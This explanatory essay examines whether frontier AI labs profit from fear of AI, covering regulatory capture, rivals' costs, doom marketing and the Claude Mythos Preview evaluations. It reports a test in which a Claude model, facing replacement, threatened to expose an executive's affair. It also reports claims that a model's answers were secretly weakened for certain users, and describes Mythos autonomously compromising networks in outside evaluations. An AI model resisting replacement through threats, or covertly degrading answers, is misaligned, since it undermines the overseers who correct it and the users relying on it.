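# Do Frontier AI Labs Benefit from Public Fear of AI? Regulatory Capture, Shut-Out Competitors and Government Rescue

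## The accusation and the concepts needed to judge it

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The leaders of all three have publicly warned that AI could do great harm, up to human extinction, and some have asked governments to regulate it. Such warnings are risk narratives, which are public accounts of how AI could cause serious harm, from job losses to extinction. Since 2023 critics have argued that the labs benefit from the fear these accounts create. They say frightened lawmakers may write rules that small competitors cannot meet, customers may take the danger as proof that the product is powerful, and a government may rescue an AI company that runs out of money because it fears the wider damage if the company fails. Defenders reply that the labs believe their warnings and lose business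 because of them.

The dispute reached the White House in October 2025. On 13 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), the text of a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley, California. Clark recalled seeing shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. People who turn the light on AI, he said, find instead "a real and mysterious creature". He said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems pursue goals in ways their makers did not intend and partly because they had begun to help build their successors.

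David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 14 October 2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

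The immediate dispute was over state law. Axios' *New AI battle* reports that the White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic called "too blunt", and that Anthropic endorsed a California bill on frontier models after the moratorium failed. A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that the California law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

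Clark's remark in the talk that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" is awkward for Anthropic, because a suspicious reader can take it as a plan. In context, Clark was urging the labs to listen to labor groups and religious leaders, and inviting the public to force the labs to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. So Clark did see a political use for public alarm, but didn't discuss whether Anthropic would earn anything from the resulting policies.

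### How the accusation developed

The charge was more than two years old when Sacks made it. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that the government might license powerful models. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the answers when Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of a new AI agency. Altman warned of a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, called the peril regulatory capture, meaning rules so heavy that "only the big players can do it". Marcus also agreed with everything Altman had just told the senators. A lab's chief executive and a critic of the industry had therefore both voiced the worry about shut-out before it became an accusation.

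A one-sentence statement followed two weeks later, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not. Meta was then the leading American publisher of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify.

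That autumn the objection became a claim about motive. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were creating fear of extinction. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that a few companies would control AI if their attempt at regulatory capture succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, replied that the conspiracy theory did not fit the fact that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported all three remarks. LeCun repeated the accusation when Anthropic publicised a cyberattack that used AI. Fortune reported that he told a worried senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture".

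The largest dispute came in August 2026. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that every private company except Anthropic might one day disappear. A spokesperson for Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reported that Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, renewed the capture charge and mocked the idea of an AI regulator as a motor-vehicle office where models would queue for approval. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones.

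By the end of 2026 the suspicion had spread beyond one political camp, though it led people to different policies. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted tougher regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. On the right, The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), published on 3 December, raised the question of who would gain most from Amodei's proposals. Among legal scholars, Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds a recurring cycle from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then pass laws that entrench the firms already there. Dickinson therefore favors fewer rules and would rely mostly on the general law of fraud, contract and injury.

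### Regulatory capture and related ideas

Regulatory capture means steering regulation toward an industry's private interest and away from the public's. The columnist Erick Erickson gives a standard example in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026): the airlines captured the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

The theory of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", although Stigler never used that phrase there. Carrigan and Coglianese lay out his reasoning in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. The state has a power to coerce that no private party has, and businesses want it to use that power in four ways: to pay them subsidies, to keep out new competitors, to hold back substitute products (or help complementary ones), and to fix prices.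 They usually prefer entry barriers over subsidies, since newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. They often get their way because a few firms with a great deal at stake will organise and spend money, while millions of voters, each with little at stake, have little reason even to follow the issue. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". In the same passage, which Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018) reproduces, he also allowed that regulation may be "thrust upon" an industry.

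Stigler's evidence for his theory was weak. He found that US states in the 1930s set stricter limits on truck weights where railroad hauls were short and trucks competed hardest with trains, and he inferred that the railroads had obtained protection. But states with long hauls also tend to have fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, so legislators who cared only about road safety might have set the same limits. Carrigan and Coglianese add that Stigler assumed, without showing it, that private and public interests conflicted, when one rule can serve both. Likewise, to establish that an AI safety law is a product of capture, critics must show what the public lost, not only that the law suits Anthropic.

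Ernesto Dal Bó's survey *Regulatory Capture* (2006) covers several ways firms gain influence, including officials who move between agency and industry, lobbyists who supply the information regulators rely on, and outright pressure. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter definition, under which regulation is captured only if an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs it away from the public interest. They complained that most people who allege capture never try to establish cause and effect, according to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* By their standard, Sacks's post alleges capture but does not establish it.

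Capture can also make regulation either too strict or too lenient. The airlines wanted a strict gatekeeper, but after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, critics accused the US offshore drilling agency of being too lenient. One commentator, quoted by Carpenter and Moss, called it "a rubber stamp for BP". An AI lab could likewise capture regulation by obtaining rules too heavy for its rivals or too light to constrain the lab itself, and evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

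In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle coined the term "Bootleggers and Baptists" for a coalition in which one group wants a rule on principle and another profits from it. In the original example, Baptists campaigned to close liquor stores on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, welcomed a day without competition. The two groups need not meet or even like each other. According to ProMarket, a demand for regulation often begins with a genuine public concern, which special interests then use for their own ends.

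Raising rivals' costs means gaining an advantage through a rule or practice that costs competitors more than it costs oneself. The Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 is an example. Its fixed administrative costs led many smaller banks to exit, according to Conversable Economist (2022). Suppose an AI safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, so the rule would take about 0.015 percent of it. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would lose half of it. An exemption for small companies removes this effect for those that qualify, which is why so much of the dispute is about thresholds, the levels of computing power, spending or revenue above which a law applies.

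The same idea reconciles two complaints from August 2026 that seem to conflict. Baker objected that Amodei's gloom was turning the public against AI and making business harder for AI companies. Sacks objected that the gloom served Anthropic. They could both be right if it hurts every AI company but hurts Anthropic's competitors most.

Two further concepts concern public money. Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss, as when a bank makes reckless loans because it expects taxpayers to cover them. It can arise even when the state has promised nothing. Investors lent to the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at low interest rates because they assumed the US government would back the companies, as it did in 2008. Economists call this assumption an implicit guarantee. Industrial policy is government support for chosen industries through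 subsidies, loans, purchases, tariffs or ownership. A current example is the British government's £500 million fund for domestic AI, which Kahn mentions.

### Benefit, intent and truth

Much of the argument goes wrong because people treat three separate questions as one: whether the labs benefit from fear of AI, whether they spread it in order to benefit, and whether the dangers are real.

US law requires companies to prove that a new medicine is safe and works, and Conversable Economist notes that large, established firms can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. Big drug makers therefore gain something from the public's fear of bad drugs, but it doesn't follow that they invented the fear, and it certainly doesn't follow that bad drugs are harmless. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, made a similar point about AI in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting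 Some Long Overdue Blowback*, suggesting that people who warn of doom might be helping big companies "unintentionally".

Proof of bad intent would not settle the accusation either. A company can set out to frighten lawmakers and fail, or get a law that hurts it. Stigler himself thought politics was too unpredictable for every industry to get what it wants. A company can also exploit a real danger, as a smoke alarm maker does when it uses pictures of burned houses to sell alarms.

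We cannot infer people's motives for warning about AI from whether it is dangerous. A lab may warn of a real danger for its own gain, and may still win or lose from the rules that follow, while people who warn of an imaginary danger may be sincere but mistaken. In 2023, according to Business Insider, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, described belief in extinction risk as a "quasi-religious ideology" that large companies were using to promote their products. Her charge implies that some people sincerely believe in the risk and that companies exploit their belief. Hinton's resignation from Google is good evidence that he was sincere, but it is weak evidence about executives who stayed in the industry, and it cannot show that extinction is likely.

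Charges of hypocrisy are weak evidence, and only about intent. Axios accused both sides of it in October 2025. It said Anthropic professed fear while raising billions to advance AI, and Sacks complained of capture although he and others on the White House AI team came from moneyed technology circles. Clark said in his talk that the frontier labs were spending tens of billions of dollars that year on infrastructure for AI training, with hundreds of billions to follow. People might spend that much on something they say they fear because they expect others to build it anyway, or because they do not fear it much. Cases where a lab's stated beliefs conflict with its profits, such as its response to a rule that would cost it money, are better evidence of intent. Judging whether the labs benefit requires evidence on compliance costs, revenue and contracts, and judging whether AI is dangerous requires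 technical evidence, which lobbying records do not contain.

### Fear of AI, of China and of collapse

People in this debate also use "fear" for three different worries, and each could bring the labs a different benefit.

Fear of AI itself is the worry that the technology will cause harm, whether by taking jobs, helping criminals or escaping human control. This fear could lead to safety rules that burden the leading labs less than their rivals. It could also serve as advertising, because people may assume that a product that might end the world is powerful.

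Fear of losing to China mostly pushes the other way, and could bring the labs lighter rules, defence contracts and public help with power and data centers. Altman called for regulation in 2023, but in Senate testimony two years later he argued that to keep winning, America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Sacks used the same fear to argue against an AI regulator, which he said would handicap the United States. In the October 2025 statement, Amodei used it to argue against selling advanced American chips to China. Withholding the chips would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Arguments about China can thus be as self-interested as arguments about extinction, though critics of the labs' "fear-mongering" seldom include them.

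Fear of economic collapse is the worry that AI investment will fail and drag down lenders, stock markets and the wider economy. It could lead the government to offer loans, guarantees or a rescue, which would create moral hazard. This fear is hard to reconcile with fear of AI itself, because it assumes that companies may earn too little from a technology that others fear is too powerful. A lab that wanted a rescue would have to persuade the government that its failure would harm the economy, and evidence that its models were dangerous would not be enough to show that.

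### The four positions

Sacks, Ng and LeCun argue that warnings about AI help the leading labs shut out smaller companies and open-weight models. Whittaker and others argue that talk of extinction sells the product and distracts from harms AI already causes, such as copyright theft and lost work. Amodei and Clark say that the labs believe their own warnings and that the rules they support burden the labs most. A fourth group argues that the labs actually use their influence to weaken regulation. This group can cite the draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of how much state law it would have overridden.

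## The case that safety warnings help leading labs shut out rivals

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the fullest early version of the shut-out accusation in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published three weeks after Altman's Senate testimony. He sorted the people calling for AI rules into Yandle's two groups. The Baptists sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity. The Bootleggers were chief executives who would earn more if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" safe from start-ups and open source. Andreessen thought the Baptists were wrong about extinction because a program has no goals of its own. His accusation does not depend on that, and he wrote that Bootleggers often get what they want "even when the Baptists are right". He would let large AI companies build as fast as they can without protection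 from competition, and would put no regulatory barriers in the way of open source.

Other critics think open-weight models are the competition the labs fear most. The investor Bill Gurley told an audience in September 2023 that the leading companies were criticising open source in Washington "because they know it's their biggest threat", as Fortune (2023) reported. Ng has explained that a lab loses customers when someone else gives away a model comparable to one it spent billions of dollars training. In an August 2026 interview that The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarises, he added that regulation would charge newcomers a "high toll" that established companies could absorb. He had told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that fear of extinction was "a weapon for lobbyists" and could lead to licensing, according to Business Insider.

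LeCun went further in June 2026, saying that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal" (French Tech Journal, *LLM-pilled*). The next month, Amodei said he opposed a ban and instead wanted measures including mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Such a requirement could still hurt open-weight developers more, because they cannot repair or withdraw a model after publishing its weights, as a company can when it keeps the model on its own servers. If passing the test depends on that ability, an open model will fail however rich its developer is. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) judged that closed-model labs stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models.

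LeCun and Ng accept some regulation. LeCun wants rules wherever a deployed AI system may greatly affect people's rights. He opposes rules on research and development because, he says, they would lead to regulatory capture by big tech (CFA Institute, 2026). Ng (2023), in *Keep Open Source Free!*, made the same distinction between a model and the products people build with it. If rules covered only products, anyone could still train and publish a model.

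Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, is more worried about who controls access to AI. He says Amodei predicted that Anthropic might one day be the only private company, and he took this as a sign that Amodei wants only Anthropic and the US government to decide who may use the most powerful systems. Anthropic denies that Amodei made the prediction. Even if he did, a company that expects to outgrow everyone through better technology has less need of regulation to hold back its rivals.

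The critics also point to particular policies. In 2025 Amodei argued in The New York Times against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws and for a transparency standard. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who replied that the leading state bills went well beyond transparency, to audits, liability and criminal penalties. If Chilson was right, Amodei was helping to preserve heavier rules than the one he publicly supported. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion article by the technology adviser Eric Miller, compares Anthropic to a maker of patented drugs that designs the approval process for generic ones. Miller names independent testing, compliance frameworks and controls on chip exports as the barriers. But he also says the chip controls spurred China to develop its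 own chip industry, which hurts American chipmakers and does not obviously help Anthropic.

Erickson noted in The Alpena News that Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing AI development asked Congress for transparency and outside audits but did not mention product liability. Erickson argued that an audit costs a large company about as much as a small one, whereas liability grows with what a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic a great deal.

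### Four premises

Put together, the critics' argument needs four premises:

1. The labs' warnings make the public or lawmakers more afraid of AI.
2. That fear produces the rules the labs want.
3. Those rules cost rivals more than they cost the labs.
4. The labs gain more from weaker competition than the rules cost them.

If any of the four is false, the labs do not profit in this way, though they might still profit from fear in another.

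This case assumes that the labs' warnings made people more afraid. Amodei's view is roughly that people would have been just as afraid without them. In his August 2026 reply to Baker, he called the public's hostility "a crisis of trust" and blamed the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it had promised, Kahn reports. A British study that Ng has cited gives Amodei some support. Claims about human extinction moved people less than messages about AI in warfare, lost jobs, environmental damage and child safety, according to Blockchain News' *Andrew Ng Warns of Anti-AI Messaging Tactics*. Several of those messages are complaints about AI companies, which the companies have little reason to encourage.

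But the critics' argument can work even if the public isn't frightened, as long as a few lawmakers are. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation after Anthropic reported the AI-driven cyberattack, according to The Decoder. Ng argued in 2023 that exaggerated risks give legislators cover to pass rules that hamper open source. His version doesn't even require the legislators to be afraid themselves.

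The premise about rules would be wrong if fear led to no rules, or to rules the labs did not want. Ng (2026) himself describes an example of the second in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic then switched one of them off for every user in the world. Ng thought the restriction was unjustified, but also that Anthropic had made it more likely by marketing its products through fear.

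The labs also disagree about which rules they want. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a testing body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, while Amodei asked for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, but Anthropic did not. A lab also may not be the cause of a rule it likes. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence for Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the wave of state AI laws.

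The last two premises are about costs and profits, and economists have a theory for them.

### How a rule can pay for the company it regulates

Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), a short paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. They imagine an industry with one dominant company and a fringe of small competitors that cannot influence the price. Each small company keeps producing until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for.

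Now suppose the dominant company does something that raises its smaller rivals' cost of producing each unit. The small companies cut their output, and some of their customers turn to the dominant company, which can then charge more for the same quantity or sell more. Its own costs may rise too, but it still gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost per unit.

How far the price rises depends on three things: how readily customers give up the product when it gets dearer (the elasticity of demand, *e*), how readily the fringe changes its output when the price changes (the elasticity of its supply, *f*), and the dominant company's share of the market (*s*). If the fringe's cost of making one more unit goes up by *m*, and the dominant company holds its output steady, the model implies that

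price increase = *m* ÷ (1 + *e* ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *f*))

If both elasticities are 1 and the fringe has half the market, a rule that adds $1 to the fringe's cost per unit raises the price by 33 cents. If the fringe has a tenth of the market, the price rises by only 9 cents. So a leader gains little by burdening competitors who sell almost nothing. This makes the critics' argument more convincing about widely used open-weight models, or companies that might become large later, than about today's start-ups.

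Salop and Scheffman contrast raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its rivals give up. The predator loses money at once and may never recover it, whereas a company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately without driving anyone out, and may spend very little. They give the example of a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the company behind it, and they also list government regulation among the methods. A rule that costs every company the same can even raise an industry's profits, provided that barriers already keep newcomers out and customers will not do without the product. A small group of labs could therefore gain from a rule that gave none of them an edge over the others.

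The theory fits some AI rules better than others. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature dealt with variable costs, which rise with output. The audits and compliance staff that Erickson and Miller complain about are largely fixed costs. A company that pays for an audit and stays in business has no reason to sell less, because the audit doesn't change the cost of serving another customer. In Salop and Scheffman's model, such a cost helps the leader only if it forces some rivals to close or deters others from starting. Critics who rely on audits therefore need to show that rivals closed or abandoned plans to enter, not just that audits are expensive.

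Restrictions on inputs fit the theory better. Salop and Scheffman cite the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis of an American mining case, in which an industry-wide wage agreement hurt small, labour-intensive producers more than large, mechanised ones. A crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, one of Amodei's requests in July 2026, would have a similar effect. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. The company with the most advanced model has nobody to distil from, so it would lose little, while companies that are catching up would lose a cheap way to do so. The crackdown may be entirely justified, since distillation takes something the leader paid to build, but it would still raise rivals' costs.

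### A hypothetical audit rule

Suppose a law requires every developer, whatever its size, to spend $30 million a year on testing, audits and paperwork. That figure and the two smaller companies in the table are invented, but the largest company is the size of Anthropic in August 2026.

| Company's annual revenue | Cost if everyone must comply | Cost if companies under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
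| $65 billion | $30 million (0.05% of revenue) | $30 million (0.05%) |
| $600 million | $30 million (5%) | $30 million (5%) |
| $300 million | $30 million (10%) | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the rule takes about 200 times as large a share of the small company's revenue as of the leader's. If half of every extra dollar of sales is profit, the rule would pay for itself once it brought the leader $60 million in additional sales, less than a tenth of one percent of its revenue. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff for a complex certification process, while start-ups would face "a much steeper climb". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the compliance costs of Europe's data protection law also fell mainly on small firms.

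Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million reverses the advantage. The leader still pays $30 million and the $300 million company pays nothing, so the rule slightly favours the newcomer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends considering this kind of threshold where lawmakers want to encourage start-ups. The exemption does not help the company in the middle row, which has grown just large enough to be covered and pays a share of its revenue about 100 times the leader's. It also would not help a large publisher of open-weight models such as Meta, which can afford any audit but which Erickson names as the competitor most exposed to federal approval.

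Erickson also predicted that if Congress tied approval to the size of a model, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". He treats the threshold as a requirement that developers must meet, but a size threshold normally exempts smaller models, so a start-up with a small model would need no approval. His prediction holds only for a start-up that tries to train a model as large as the leaders'. The later section on small developers and open models covers where laws set their thresholds and what compliance costs.

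The example so far leaves out delay, which may cost the leader far more than paperwork. Suppose waiting for approval to release a new model costs any developer one percent of its annual revenue. The $65 billion company then loses $650 million, more than twenty times its compliance bill, and the $300 million company loses $3 million. The leader now gains overall only if weaker competition brings it more than $680 million in profit, up from $30 million without the delay.

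Sacks's objections are in tension. If an AI regulator created the queues and the handicap against China that he warns of, Anthropic would suffer from both. It could still benefit if its American rivals suffered more, but the worse the queues are, the less likely the leading labs are to profit from them.

### Why nobody has to lie

The argument is stronger without the claim, often made by critics, that executives invent dangers they don't believe in. Yandle's Baptists were sincere, and the bootleggers profited because of it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists (R Street Institute), and these advocates can be completely sincere while someone else profits.

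The same person can play both parts. Suppose a chief executive sincerely fears AI and wants Congress to act. When asked what a good rule would look like, the executive describes the tests the company already runs, because the company knows and trusts them. Lawmakers with little expertise adopt the suggestion. The company then meets the rule without effort and its rivals do not, although nobody planned to exclude them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, likewise notes that capture "need not be a corrupt" process.

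A rule can also help the leading labs when the danger is real. Ng has long dismissed warnings of extinction as science fiction, but he took the cybersecurity risk from Anthropic's Mythos model seriously because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng (2026) wrote, "This time round, there is actually a legitimate risk." He called the White House's June 2026 executive order a reasonable compromise, but warned that a genuine danger gives lobbyists an even more powerful weapon. He drew a comparison with the American states that require hundreds of hours of training before anyone may braid hair for money. Dirty combs can spread lice, but the licence still keeps small businesses out for little benefit.

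Such a rule does not necessarily harm the public. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a strategy that raises costs and prices leaves society worse off if it doesn't make the product more desirable. But if the rule makes customers value the product more, as independent testing of an AI model might, the gain could outweigh the higher price. Salop and Scheffman's model also leaves out harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers, and preventing such harm is the main reason people give for regulating AI.

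### A motive is not evidence of intent

The economics shows that a leading lab could have a motive for wanting safety rules, but not that any lab asked for them with that motive. Reason's advice to be skeptical "whenever the head of an incumbent firm calls for more regulation" is a sensible prompt to look at the details. But a lab might ask for mandatory testing either to exclude competitors or to make models safe, so the request alone doesn't establish its motive.

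The critics have financial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, Ng runs several AI businesses, and LeCun worked for Meta when he first made the charge. Gizmodo noted that Sacks's venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, led a $22 million funding round in an AI start-up in July 2025, and that the announcement advertised his White House position. Treating a financial interest as proof of bad faith would discredit nearly everyone in the dispute.

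Whether a lab supports exemptions for small companies is a better test of its intent. A lab that wanted to burden start-ups would oppose them, and Amodei says that many of the rules Anthropic has supported include them. This is evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants to shut out start-ups, but it is of little use in judging whether the company wants to shut out Meta or other large competitors, which the exemptions don't cover.

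Erickson was right to look at liability, because a lab that sought only rules that would cost it little would avoid it. But the absence of liability from one essay is weak evidence that Anthropic wants to avoid it. Ng objects that lobbyists have used fear of extinction to seek "unreasonable types of liability" for developers whose models other people misuse. If he is right, the fear has encouraged one of the rules that Erickson thinks Anthropic would want to avoid.

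The most damaging episode for Anthropic involved a restriction it imposed itself rather than a law. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted developers from using the model to build competing language models, arguing that it was unsafe for others to make such advances. Ng writes that the company at first secretly weakened the model's answers to users it detected doing this research. It disclosed the practice only after a backlash, and kept the restriction. Ng concluded that Anthropic had "used 'safety' arguments to hinder potential competitors". The episode shows that Anthropic acted on a safety argument in a way that disadvantaged competitors, but it does not settle what the company intended, because a lab that sincerely feared rapid AI progress might impose the same restriction.

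## The case that warnings sell the product and hide present harms

A lab could profit from fear of AI even if no new law passed. Critics, most of them on the left, argue that warnings of catastrophe are good advertising and draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has made both arguments, as has the linguist Emily Bender. Religion News Service reports that *The AI Con*, Bender's book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, discusses researchers who publicly worry about extinction. In spring 2026 Bender told the BBC that AI companies were "saying 'look over here'" to distract people from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

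The blogger Scott Alexander rightly treats advertising and distraction as separate charges, and he rejects both. Warnings work as advertising if they convince customers and investors that the product is powerful, and as distraction if they lead voters and lawmakers to neglect something they would otherwise have dealt with. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies invented the fear, but companies can still benefit from it if they didn't.

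### How danger can sell a product

The technology journalist Brian Merchant has accused the industry of "doom marketing" for years. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, defines this as using talk of extinction to convince investors, partners, consumers and the state that a company's technology is powerful. In Serazio's (2026) *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the customer reasons that if AI can wipe out civilization, "it can surely handle some work emails".

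Most companies do not publicize the dangers of their products. The writer Brian Phillips observed, in a passage reproduced on the blog ayjay (2026), that when Ford launches a pickup truck, its chief executive does not give speeches about how many more people it will kill on the highways. Being deadlier does not make a truck better, but the ability that makes an AI model dangerous may be the one that customers want to buy.

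Phillips also suggests why investors might like the warnings: a company that can end the world "controls the future", and if the world does end, the investors' losses will not matter. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an investor thinks a lab is worth $100 billion. A warning then persuades the investor that the technology has a 20 percent chance of transforming the economy, making the lab worth $2 trillion, and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, making the lab worth nothing. The lab's expected value rises to $475 billion. The chance of extinction takes only $5 billion off that figure, because an investor cannot lose more than the investment, whether the company goes bankrupt or the world ends. If the warning had persuaded the investor only of the danger, the value would have fallen to $95 billion. Doom marketing therefore works only when the audience also takes the warning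 as a claim that the technology is powerful.

Ordinary consumers may not hear warnings about AI as a sales pitch. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and of empowering entrepreneurs. Other commercials he describes show AI organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Companies therefore seem to prefer reassurance when they advertise to the general public. The argument that warnings sell AI is more plausible for investors, large corporate buyers and governments, who may want the most powerful system more than a friendly one.

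The AI industry's opponents can also end up advertising its products. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) explains it as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype about the technology it attacks. Someone who warns that emotion-reading software will manipulate whole populations, for example, assumes that the software works, which may be the claim to dispute. If Vinsel is right, the labs can benefit from fear that their opponents spread, and we can't infer the labs' intentions from that benefit.

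There is some direct evidence of Anthropic's intentions, though it concerns policymakers rather than customers. In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which a Claude model, facing replacement at a fictional company, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later said the point was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). So Anthropic did want this test to alarm people. But the team member also said the aim was to make the risk real to people who had never thought about it, and someone who believed in the risk would want that too.

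### Claude Mythos Preview

The best test of the advertising argument so far is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic declined to sell to the public. When the company announced it on 7 April 2026, it said the model's skill at hacking made it too dangerous for general release, and gave access only to selected organisations. It warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. *How scary is Claude Mythos* summarises the hundreds of pages Anthropic published about the model. Mythos had worked out how to build web pages that let the model write to the kernel, the most protected layer of the operating system, when a fully updated computer visited them. Existing tests of hacking ability had also become too easy for it.

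Rivals and critics called this marketing. Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that it was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering them a shelter for $100 million (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). Sacks made a similar charge that month. *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) quotes Phillips's view that the industry had used "too dangerous to release" as a tactic before. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019, citing the risk of misuse.

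Altman had an obvious interest in belittling a competitor's model. He was also an odd person to object to frightening talk, since Merchant credits him with bringing the idea of a super-powerful AI to prominence by calling his own technology an existential risk. But Altman knows how AI companies sell their products, and his point does not depend on whether Mythos was really dangerous. Bender's criticism does depend on that, because she described the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", and outsiders can check such claims.

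The British government's AI Security Institute did so soon after the announcement. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up over previous frontier models". The model solved 73 percent of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, taking over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

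A month later the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. In February the institute had estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

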